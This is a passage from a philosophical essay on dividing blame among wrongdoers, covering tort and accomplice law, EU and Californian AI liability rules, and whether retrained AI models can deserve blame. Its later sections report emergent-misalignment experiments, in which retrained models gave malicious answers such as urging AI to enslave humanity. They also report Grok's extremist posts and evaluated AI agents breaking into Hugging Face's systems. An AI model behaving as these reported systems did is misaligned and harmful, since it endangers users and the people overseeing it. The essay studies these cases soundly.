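These overseers would need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that the two requirements can conflict. The people who best understand how a company retrains its models are likely to be the colleagues and friends of those who do it. An outsider might judge more freely but not know which questions to ask. Even good overseers would reduce only future gaps. Appointing someone now doesn't make anyone to blame for a past harm that nobody could have foreseen or had a duty to look for.

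## Punishment, compensation and the law on several wrongdoers

Even when everyone agrees who was to blame for a harm, someone still has to decide who pays for it. A victim who has lost $100,000 can't collect that sum from each guilty person, so courts divide the compensation among them. This doesn't by itself show that blame is divided too, or that it has a fixed total as the compensation does.

Compensation has a fixed total, but the victim's loss sets that total. If a storm had done the damage, the loss would still be $100,000, though no one would be to blame.

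Punishment has no fixed total to be divided among wrongdoers. Suppose a court sends a murderer to prison for twenty years, and five years later the police catch a woman who planned and carried out the killing with him. No court would take ten years off his sentence and give them to her. Judges may be more lenient with someone who played a minor role, but they do so because of what he did, and they don't add the years he is spared to anyone else's sentence.

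So if we judge blame by its consequences, compensation and punishment support opposite answers. Punishment is probably the better guide, because it is meant to respond to guilt, whereas people can owe compensation without being guilty of anything.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose two careless drivers, Rosa and Karl, collide and injure a cyclist, whose loss is $100,000. A jury finds Rosa 70 percent at fault and Karl 30 percent.

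Under several liability, each driver owes only their own share, so Rosa owes $70,000 and Karl $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can demand the whole $100,000 from either of them. If she gets it all from Karl, he can recover $70,000 from Rosa. The cyclist never receives more than $100,000, and if both drivers can pay, the final amount each one pays is the same under either rule.

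The rules differ when one driver can't pay. According to the California Supreme Court, the state once applied joint and several liability to every kind of loss, including pain and distress. Voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, and under *Civil Code section 1431.2* defendants now owe only their own percentage of the damages for non-economic losses such as pain. Suppose the cyclist has $60,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $40,000 in damages for pain, and Rosa is bankrupt. Karl then owes all of the $60,000 and 30 percent of the $40,000.

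| Rule | Karl pays | The cyclist goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| California's mixed rule | $72,000 | $28,000 |

Karl's driving is equally bad in all three rows. The vote in 1986 reduced what people like him owed, but it can't have made them less to blame for their accidents. The choice between the rules is about who should bear the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, an innocent victim or another wrongdoer who was less at fault.

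The jury's percentages sum to 100 because the jury has to divide up 100 percent, just as the people whom Forsyth and colleagues asked to apportion responsibility had to divide a whole. Someone who thinks blame is duplicated can also produce such percentages. Suppose Sally's blame is 0.4, that of the psychologists who altered her is 1, and George's family has lost $100,000. Dividing each party's blame by the total, 1.4, makes Sally's share about $28,600 and the psychologists' about $71,400. Each would owe half if both were fully to blame, but also if both deserved a blame of only 0.1, so the shares show how the two wrongdoers compare but not how much blame either deserves.

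Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should owe compensation only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He reasons that tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, is a system of corrective justice, in which wrongdoers put right the losses they have wrongly caused.

Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which meet and burn down a barn worth $100,000. If either fire alone would have destroyed the barn, each person fully caused the loss on Kaiserman's account of causation, so each seems liable for all of it, though the owner can collect only once. If both fires were necessary and contributed equally, each person owes $50,000. If lightning started one of these two necessary fires, the person who started the other still owes $50,000, and the owner bears the rest.

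The last result is hard on the owner, who would receive the full amount if the law treated the careless person's fire as the cause of the whole loss. A defender of partial liability could reply that insurance is a better remedy for bad luck than making a wrongdoer pay for the effects of lightning. Either way, compensation is limited to the value of the barn, and people can disagree about who should pay it without thinking that blame is limited too.

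### Helpers whom the law calls murderers

Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. In English law, murder requires an unlawful killing and an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. But under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, people who aid, abet, counsel or procure a serious crime can be tried and punished in the same way as the principal, the person who commits it.

*Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) describes a gun trader who sells a man a gun knowing that he wants it for a murder, but not caring whether the victim lives or dies. The man kills his victim, and the trader is guilty of murder too, although she killed nobody and didn't intend a death. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England, so both receive life sentences for one death.

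Kaiserman thinks the law should abolish accomplice liability, partly because it ignores how little a helper may have done. American courts have held that someone who minds a thief's baby while he empties a cash register is guilty of theft, and that someone who brings lunch to a man making illegal liquor is guilty of making it. In a 2010 report on public attitudes in England, nearly 80 percent of people thought murder was an inappropriate charge for those who help or encourage a killer.

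Judges can often pass a lighter sentence on a minor helper, but not when the sentence is mandatory. Kaiserman also thinks the name of the crime matters. If a woman looks after a man's dog while he is out killing someone, it seems unfair to call them both murderers, even if she gets a shorter sentence.

Accomplice liability has the opposite fault when the person who does the harm is innocent of the crime. Suppose a man hands his friend a loaded gun, assures him that it contains only blanks, and encourages him to fire it at someone to frighten her. She dies. The friend didn't intend to hurt her, so he has not committed murder, and there is no murder for the man to have assisted. Yet the man seems far more to blame than the gun trader.

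English law usually solves this with the innocent agent rule, which treats the man as having killed her himself, using the friend as a tool. Kaiserman doubts that the friend is innocent, since the friend meant to frighten her. Kaiserman adds that a person can't commit some crimes through someone else. For example, if a man has forgotten that he is married and a woman encourages him to marry again, she hasn't committed bigamy.

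In 1975, the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a husband who had falsely assured another man that his wife consented to sex with the man. The court quashed the other man's rape conviction because he had believed she consented, but upheld the husband's conviction as an accomplice, reasoning that she had been raped all the same. Kaiserman objects that, as the law defined rape, the husband was convicted of helping with a crime that nobody had committed.

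His most basic objection is that it is wrong to convict people of crimes that others committed. He would replace accomplice liability with new crimes of contributing to a harm, so the gun trader would be guilty of contributing to a death. Her sentence would depend on the size of her contribution as well as the usual factors.

To measure contributions, Kaiserman compares how likely each cause made the harm. If events *X*₁ to *Xₙ* together caused a harm *Y*, then

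contribution of *Xᵢ* = P(*Y* | *Xᵢ*) / [P(*Y* | *X*₁) + … + P(*Y* | *Xₙ*)],

where P(*Y* | *Xᵢ*) is the probability of *Y* given *Xᵢ*, with the background conditions held fixed. Suppose guns are easy to buy but the victim is in hiding, and only one person knows where. That person tells the killer. Let the probability of the death be 0.9 given this tip, 0.3 given the gun sale and 0.3 given the killer's own determination. These sum to 1.5, so the tip contributed 0.6 and the gun sale 0.2. If guns had been scarce and the victim easy to find, the gun trader would have contributed more.

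Such contributions always sum to 1, but people's degrees of responsibility need not. The killer's shot was enough by itself to cause the death, so he is fully responsible for it (degree 1). As far as causation is concerned, the informant is responsible to degree 0.6 and the gun trader to degree 0.2.

Contract killing is a problem for the proposal. It implies that if the assassin could have turned down the money, the boss who hired him only contributed to the death and wouldn't be guilty of murder. Many people would think this too lenient. Kaiserman could reply that the boss's intention still calls for a severe sentence, and he sets aside cases in which people act together for separate treatment. But his view implies that a manipulator who persuades is less responsible for the result than one who compels, which is hard to reconcile with Blomberg's argument about Stringer.

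### When a later free act breaks the link

English law needs a special rule for the gun trader partly because it doesn't regard her as having caused the death. Under the autonomy doctrine, the killer's free decision breaks the causal link between the sale and the death. She isn't a killer in law, but the 1861 Act lets a court punish her as if she were. Neither rule makes Stringer liable, and according to Blomberg, he would escape liability in every legal system Blomberg knows of, because he only told Omar the truth.

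The English case *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773) shows a limit of the doctrine. A man threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves or their goods, and it exploded in the face of a third, who lost an eye. The court held the first man liable because the two who threw it on had only been trying to protect themselves.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore dismisses talk of breaking a chain of causation as "metaphysical gibberish". Kaiserman thinks it makes sense if we take judges to be asking whether the first act left the next person any reasonable alternative. If it didn't, the first act was enough to bring about the harm, and the first person is fully responsible. If it did, the first person may still have contributed. Kaiserman applies this to Iago, whose lies provoke Othello into killing Desdemona. If we think anyone in Othello's place would have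 had to do the same, Iago caused her death. If we think Othello could have acted otherwise, Iago probably only contributed to it.

This test is hard to apply to Sally. Kaiserman says that it depends on what we can reasonably expect of people in light of their goals, desires and interests, but the psychologists replaced Sally's goals. Given her new ones, no one could expect her to spare George, which suggests that the psychologists alone caused his death. By the standards we apply to Othello, though, leaving George alone was an easy alternative. The test works well for threats because a threat doesn't change its victim's values.

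German law can treat both the person who kills and the person who gets him to do it as perpetrators. Its criminal code defines a perpetrator as someone who commits a crime personally or through another person. Usually the other person is innocent, such as a child or someone who has been deceived. But German courts also recognize a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", who commits a crime through someone who is guilty of it too.

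In the Cat King case, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1988, two people persuaded a suggestible man that an evil being called the Cat King would kill millions unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, and she survived. The court held that he was guilty of attempted murder despite the deception, because he could have realized that killing her was wrong. It also held that the two who had deceived him were perpetrators of the same attempted murder, not just helpers, even though he was guilty too.

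In 1994 the same court extended the idea to members of East Germany's National Defense Council, who were responsible for the border regime under which guards shot people trying to escape. It treated the leaders as perpetrators of the killings although the guards were fully responsible too. The legal scholar Claus Roxin had developed the theory behind this in the 1960s. He argued that the leaders of such an organization control the crime because they can replace any subordinate who refuses. Deery and Nahmias use a similar kind of robustness to identify the source of an act, but they infer that the manipulated person is less responsible, while the German court blamed both the leaders and the guards.

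### European and Californian rules on altered AI

A law on altered AI systems might transfer responsibility from the original developer to the company that changed the system, divide it between them, or duplicate it so that each is responsible for the whole.

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on the "provider", typically the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an online text of the rule with its 2026 amendments, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified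 that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

This transfers only duties under the AI Act. If the original company knowingly sold a dangerous system, the article does not remove its blame for doing so.

The transfer of responsibility works best when one company deliberately makes one large change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for junior jobs. The retailer then reconfigures it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. The retailer has probably become the provider. The answer is less clear if it only retrains the system on the past year's applications, although retraining might change how well the system works for different groups of people. Much depends on which changes the original vendor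 foresaw when it assessed the system's safety, so vendors can influence who becomes responsible later.

In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to watch patients afterward. The second uses the first one's risk scores to decide when to raise an alarm. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because the second system was tested with the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the duties may not move to anyone new. CERRE also thinks the article is poorly suited to AI agents that take on high-risk work that no one assigned to them.

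Different rules cover general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the Commission's July 2025 guidance treats a company that modifies such a model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The company's duties then cover only the modification. The original developer remains responsible for the original model, so this rule divides the duties. Like Braham and van Hees's voters, each party answers for a different feature of the result.

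Under the guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification passes a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick also discusses this threshold in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The threshold is a poor measure of a change in apparent values, because the retraining that made models malicious in Betley's experiments took far less computing power. A company could therefore turn a helpful model into a harmful one without becoming its provider.

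Another law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for harm from AI systems. It applies to products, including software and AI, that companies first supply from December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer.

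Suppose a company sells an AI system that recommends insulin doses. Another company retrains it without permission, once the original maker no longer has any control over it, and sells the new version. A patient follows its advice and suffers a loss of €100,000. Who has to pay depends on where the defect came from:

- If the retraining introduced the defect, the retrainer owes €100,000. The maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the system.
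- If the defect was there from the start and the retraining didn't affect that part of the system, the maker owes €100,000, and the retrainer can escape by proving this.
- If the original system miscalculated some doses and the retraining disabled a warning that would have caught the errors, both may be liable. The patient can claim the full €100,000 from either, and whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

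In the last case, the directive duplicates responsibility toward the patient and leaves the companies to divide the cost. If the maker agreed to the retraining, it can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later. Its liability to the patient also stays the same if a hacker exploits a defect in the system to change the doses. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes.

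Even the division between the companies need not follow blame, because a small software company can get a manufacturer to agree in advance not to seek money from it. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a retrained customer service model invents cancellation fees, customers who lose money have to rely on other laws.

The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), mentions a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for funeral travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions,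 but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger $812.02. The committee knew of no case in which such a defense had succeeded.

Business groups worried that the bill would also stop companies from presenting evidence about who else was at fault. Under the final law, companies can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. A jury might therefore find a developer 60 percent at fault and the company that retrained its model 40 percent, but neither could reduce its share by blaming the model's autonomy. The law doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, since the victim still has to prove the case against each defendant.

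AB 316 does not settle whether an AI model could deserve blame. Legislators could support it because they think models are mere tools, or because they think a model's guilt would not excuse its developer.

### How far the law is a guide to blame

Courts regularly divide compensation for a loss among several people without dividing their guilt. This is strong evidence against the argument that blame must be divided because compensation is. Criminal law also gives some support to the duplicated view. Courts in England and Germany convict several people of the same killing without dividing one punishment among them, and few people find this confused. Anyone who thinks that the blame for a murder has a fixed total has to explain why this practice isn't unjust.

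The support is limited because legislators and judges want not only to give people what they deserve but also to deter crime, protect victims and have rules that courts can apply. The woman who minds the killer's dog may be legally guilty of murder, but it doesn't follow that she is as much to blame as he is. An acquittal may reflect missing evidence, as the collapse of the ferry prosecution did. An English court might also convict someone as an accomplice whom a German court would call a perpetrator, though he deserves the same amount of blame in both countries.

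The law is even less useful for testing the excuse view. English law's insanity defense requires a disease of the mind that prevented the defendant from knowing what she was doing or that it was wrong. Sally planned the murder with a clear head and knew that it was a crime, so a court might well convict her. But judges have never dealt with a defendant whose values somebody replaced overnight, and they have good practical reasons not to investigate where every defendant's values came from. A conviction would show that Sally had no recognized defense, but not that she deserved the blame.

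## Developers and the AI models they retrain

Everyone agrees that Sally can deserve blame, and the dispute is about whether she has an excuse. An AI model may not be able to deserve blame at all, in which case blaming it would make no more sense than blaming the pigeon that dropped a nut into the businessman's coffee. So we have to ask whether a retrained model can deserve blame before we compare its blame with its developer's.

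### The case against blaming a model

The usual objection to blaming an AI model is that blame requires some capacity that machines lack. Keshet (2026) makes this objection about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and usually picks one partly at random. Keshet denies that this is choosing. He thinks a responsible agent has to commit itself to what it says and act for reasons, and that a language model does neither. In his view, its words have meaning only in a derived way, as a printed sentence does.

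The philosopher Robert Sparrow instead argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least conceive of rewarding or punishing them. He doubted that this makes sense for a robot that can't suffer.

Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that whatever capacity a critic says robots lack, an engineer can promise to build it into the next version. So they assume robots have all of these capacities, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to examine their own values and adopt the ones that reasons support best. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities. In this respect it resembles Beth, whose dean had brainwashers turn her into a copy of Ann.

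The brainwashers replaced Beth's existing values, but a new robot has none to replace. To address this difference, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's 1995 example of a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's judgement, because the agent had none to bypass. Mele still counted the values as compelled, because the agent can't do anything of its own accord that would let it lose them, and it didn't arrange to be in that position.

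A robot that learns can change many of its values. But Hakli and Mäkelä think it needs some goal from the start, such as a reward to maximize, since otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Its makers choose that goal, which guides everything the robot learns and which the robot can't get rid of. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of the goal. They offer the argument as support for the common intuition that robots aren't moral agents, and don't claim to have settled the question.

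Human beings are a problem for the argument because they also begin life with motives they didn't choose and can't lose, such as the wish to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that it matters how an agent gets its motives, and that engineering is closer to manipulation than to the way people normally acquire their characters. But they also accept Mele's point that a value can be compelled without any agent compelling it. If evolution can compel a value as well as an engineer can, it is hard to see why engineering should be treated differently.

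Their claim about goals also fits some machines better than others. Developers use rewards during training to adjust the numbers that determine a language model's output. But the finished model doesn't calculate a reward when it answers a customer, and nobody has shown that it wants whatever the reward measured.

Mele's stricter condition from 2019 gives less support for excusing a retrained model than his earlier example does. It excuses someone like Sally partly because she was responsible for her old values. Any values a language model had before retraining also came from its developer, so a retrained model is in some ways closer to Ernie, who had a designer from the beginning, than to Sally. Anyone who holds Ernie responsible, as Fischer does, could also hold a model with the right capacities responsible.

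### The case for

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. In Gudmunsen's view, each of the replies philosophers have given to cases like Ernie's allows for this, though some make a responsible agent much harder to design than others. If responsibility only requires an agent to respond to reasons, the designer has to build a mind that can do that. If it requires agents to have shaped their own values, the designer also has to give the agent time and freedom to do so.

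Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, starts from companies. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit gave three conditions for holding an agent morally responsible, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes in full. In short:

- The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
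- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

None of these conditions concerns consciousness or the agent's history. List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might meet the requirements for responsible agency. He treats consciousness as a separate matter, which might justify giving AI systems a stronger moral status but remains "very hypothetical". In a 2025 article, he adds that whether an AI system has free will depends on whether we can best explain its behavior by treating it as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it does, not on whether its workings are random or its behavior unpredictable. If he is right, Keshet's point about random sampling is true but doesn't decide the question.

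Dai thinks AI fails the control condition. A system may represent complicated moral judgements, but control means being able to act on them, and much research only asks language models what they would do in invented dilemmas. This objection is stronger against a chatbot that can only reply than against an AI agent that spends money or changes files on someone's behalf.

Accounts based on reasons suggest testing whether a model responds to reasons. Suppose a model recommends a long walk to one customer but advises another, who mentions a broken ankle, to rest. It has responded to a reason, at least outwardly. A critic can reply that a thermostat also changes its behavior when the facts change. Talbert's account sets a higher standard, since it requires an action to express a judgement about how much other people matter. List and Keshet disagree about whether a machine could ever make such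 a judgement, mainly because they disagree about what having one involves. Evidence about behavior alone is unlikely to settle their disagreement, since Keshet already accepts that the models produce coherent text that people can evaluate morally.

### If only the developer can be to blame

If a model can't deserve blame, the question is how much its developer deserves. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the developer sometimes deserves none, even if the machine has done serious harm. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to do either, so it would be unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) extends the worry to AI agents that act with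 little supervision. A reckless user or poor design might give an agent a reckless attitude to risk, and the agent could then do harm for which nobody is accountable.

Developers usually know that their models are unpredictable, which weakens unpredictability as an excuse. A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't defend himself by saying he had no idea what it would do. Developers likewise know that models sometimes mislead people and give dangerous advice, so on Kaiserman's account of foresight they can be responsible for harms of these kinds even when the exact mistake surprises them. They would still be less to blame than someone who intended the harm, and they might have a full excuse for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

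Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap would be so bad. Peter Königs asked in 2022 what the problem with such gaps is, and John Danaher argued in the same year that they can be welcome when they relieve people of tragic choices. Daniel Tigard had already denied that technology creates such gaps at all. A gap also seems more disturbing if every wrong carries a fixed amount of blame, because some of that blame then falls on no one. Without a fixed total, a gap only means that everyone involved has a good excuse.

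According to Da Silva's *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), List would close the gap in advance by having regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take over the liability. Da Silva disputes this condition. Such an agreement could at most settle who pays, because signing a contract to cover harm that somebody else causes doesn't make the signer guilty of it.

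Another idea is to blame the developer and the model together, as a single agent. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that hybrid agents made up of people and machines can't be morally responsible either.

### A model that changed more than anyone asked

If a model can deserve blame, though, the insecure code experiments that Betley and colleagues published in 2025 offer a realistic counterpart to Sally. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions. The researchers called the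 effect emergent misalignment.

Two comparisons suggest that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. Training on secure code didn't produce malicious answers, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it to teach a security class. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

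Researchers at OpenAI soon found the effect outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training a model on the incorrect answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but training on the correct ones didn't. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

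Smaller models can change in the same way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside those fields 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave aligned answers to more than 95 percent of test questions before retraining. After retraining on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time, most often to questions about safety and harm.

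The effect is less general than these figures suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues' rate fell from 20 percent to 6 percent on 48 questions chosen before the experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with 240 prompts of their own, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial features of the training examples, such as answer length.

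We can construct a hypothetical case from these experiments. To make an assistant for car owners, a company retrains a well-behaved model on thousands of repair answers, many of them wrong. A customer asks the assistant whether he can go scuba diving without training, one of the questions Wang and colleagues used. The original model would have told him to take a course, but the retrained model tells him that courses are for cowards and that any beach will do. He follows the advice and is badly injured.

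### Whether the model has an excuse

Unlike Sally, the model may have the excuse that it didn't know any better. Retraining can damage a model's knowledge and skill as well as its apparent values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models after thirteen kinds of retraining, warns that a loss of capability can lower a model's scores even when its disposition hasn't changed. If the assistant had only lost its knowledge of diving, it would have the same excuse as the nurse with the mislabelled bottles.

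Ignorance doesn't explain all the results. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding them for incorrect answers. In that thinking, some of the models described themselves as a "bad boy" or an edgy character instead of as ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The researchers suggest that models learn many characters from human writing, and that training on bad answers brings out a nasty one because such a character would give them.

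In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. In their experiments, the retrained models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training examples. Models that were only instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the retraining resembles a version of Sally's case in which the psychologists strengthen a cruel streak she already has. On Li and colleagues' account, it is more like teaching someone a bad habit that spreads from one situation to similar ones. For Mele, valuing something requires believing that it is good. A habit can spread without such a belief, so on this account it is less clear that the company changed the model's values at all.

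Sally's new values also made it almost inevitable that she would commit murder, but the model's answer was not almost inevitable. Even among the models trained on bad financial advice, about two in three answers were not misaligned. If Montminy and Tinney are right that blame decreases as doing right becomes harder, the model had a much weaker excuse than Sally. But people usually blame someone for a settled attitude or a deliberate choice, and an agent that usually gives decent advice but sometimes gives vicious advice, depending partly on random sampling, may have neither.

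### What the developer knew

The developer's blame depends on what it intended and could foresee. Four versions of the case have the same training examples, the same retrained model and the same answer about diving. They differ only in the company's state of mind, and we can count the company as one party, whatever its employees' separate roles:

- It wanted an assistant that harms people and chose wrong car advice because nobody would suspect it. Wang and colleagues warn that innocent-looking data could get past safeguards in this way.
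- It knew that the bad examples might make the model dangerous, but didn't want to pay for checking them.
- It had no idea of the danger, but would have known about it if it had taken ordinary care.
- It did the retraining in 2023, when nobody could reasonably have expected such an effect.

The first version is the only one in which the company manipulates the model into giving the diving advice. In the others, it meant to change how the model talks about cars.

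Betley and colleagues' discovery changed where the line falls between the last two versions, and a company that knows of it can take steps to reduce the risk. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern linked to bad characters became more active even when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model still passed every behavioral test.

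Developers might even predict some of the change before they start. Li and colleagues compared 822 test questions with the training examples and found that the closer a question was to the examples, the more malicious the retrained model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean the pattern held perfectly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's internal activity before retraining can predict how well its answers will score afterward.

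These results don't make every such harm foreseeable. Li and colleagues grouped the questions before calculating the correlation, which hides much of the variation between single questions. They also used training data already known to cause misalignment, so they predicted where it would show up, not whether it would occur. Schreiber and Goldstein needed a second copy of each model, trained on good code, to tell when the first went wrong. A company that hadn't noticed a few errors in its data might not know to look for misalignment. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75 percent.

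The table gives illustrative numbers for each party's blame in the four versions. On the duplicated view, the company's blame is 1 if it intended the harm, 0.75 if it knowingly took the risk, 0.25 if it was careless and 0 if it could not have known, and the model's blame is 0.5. On the divided view, the shares keep the same proportions but sum to 1. The numbers for the excuse view are based on the assumption that blame has no fixed total.

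| The company | Divided view | Duplicated view | Excuse view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the harm | Company 0.67, model 0.33 | Company 1, model 0.5 | Company 1, model 0 |
| Foresaw the risk and ignored it | Company 0.6, model 0.4 | Company 0.75, model 0.5 | Company 0.75, model 0 |
| Should have foreseen it | Company 0.33, model 0.67 | Company 0.25, model 0.5 | Company 0.25, model 0 |
| Could not have foreseen it | Company 0, model 1 | Company 0, model 0.5 | Company 0, model 0 |

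On the divided view, the model's share of the blame triples from the top row to the bottom, although the same model gives the same answer to the same customer. In the bottom row it gets all the blame, even though it was as much a victim of bad luck as Natalie. The weaker divided view avoids this by giving the retraining a share as a cause, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. If that share is two thirds, the model can be at most one third to blame. But then a company that set out to injure people through the model can be at most two thirds to blame, while someone who injured the customer by poisoning his lunch could be fully to blame.

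The duplicated view gives the more natural result, because the company's blame falls as its knowledge does and the model's blame stays the same. However, in the bottom row it blames a model that was altered by accident and could not have prevented the alteration. The excuse view does not blame the model, but it leaves nobody to blame in that row, which is the responsibility gap Matthias described.

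Defenders of the excuse view also disagree about which rows the excuse covers. If bypassing excuses the model, it does so in every row, because the retraining was the same each time. If being under somebody's control excuses the model, as on Waller's theory, it is excused only in the top row, where the company meant it to give such advice. The model would then be least to blame when its developer was most to blame, as on the divided view, although Waller doesn't assume a fixed total of blame.

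### How companies speak about it

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions and said the change violated its policies. That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update to the code around the chatbot, which it said had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

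Neither of these changes was retraining, but they show where a company places blame. xAI did not hold the model responsible, and in July it made a point of clearing it. The word "unauthorized" suggests that the wrong belonged to one employee and not to the company. That inference assumes something like a fixed total of blame, so that blaming the employee leaves less for the company. But the employee may have been fully to blame for the change, and the company could still be to blame for letting one person make it unchecked. xAI seems to have accepted part of this, since it promised stricter reviews of such changes.

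In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. The agents' role in causing the intrusion does not settle whether they can deserve blame for it, nor does it reduce the responsibility of the people who ran the evaluation.

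Anthropic discusses responsibility in more general terms in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its models to have. Anthropic holds that if someone gives Claude false information to get its help, at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm shifts to that person. This doesn't require the divided view, though the word "shifts" suggests it. On Zimmerman's view, a deceived helper can be less to blame because of her ignorance, without any of her blame passing to the liar.

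Anthropic writes that it takes full responsibility for its own actions, while admitting that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI differently. In the same document, it encourages Claude to take ownership of its choices and mistakes. These positions are easy to reconcile on the duplicated view, because a developer can be fully responsible for how it trained a model that is also responsible for what it does. They could conflict on the strict divided view whenever the developer and the model both contributed to a harm.

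These statements are better evidence of how companies want people to see an incident than of what anyone inside believes about blame, because a company that expects lawsuits has reasons to describe a failure as narrowly as it can.

### Whether blaming the model lets the developer off

Visala, writing in Finnish about robots and moral responsibility, states a common worry that if a system could be responsible for what it does, its manufacturers, users and programmers might in the worst case escape responsibility for the consequences.

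The table shows when this follows. If the company was careless and everyone regards the model as a mere tool, the company has all the blame on the divided view, because no other party is left. If people come to believe that the model can deserve blame too, the company's share falls from 1 to 0.33, although its conduct has not changed. The share of a company that intended the harm falls from 1 to 0.67. On the duplicated view, the careless company's blame stays at 0.25 and the malicious company's at 1, whether or not people believe the model can deserve blame.

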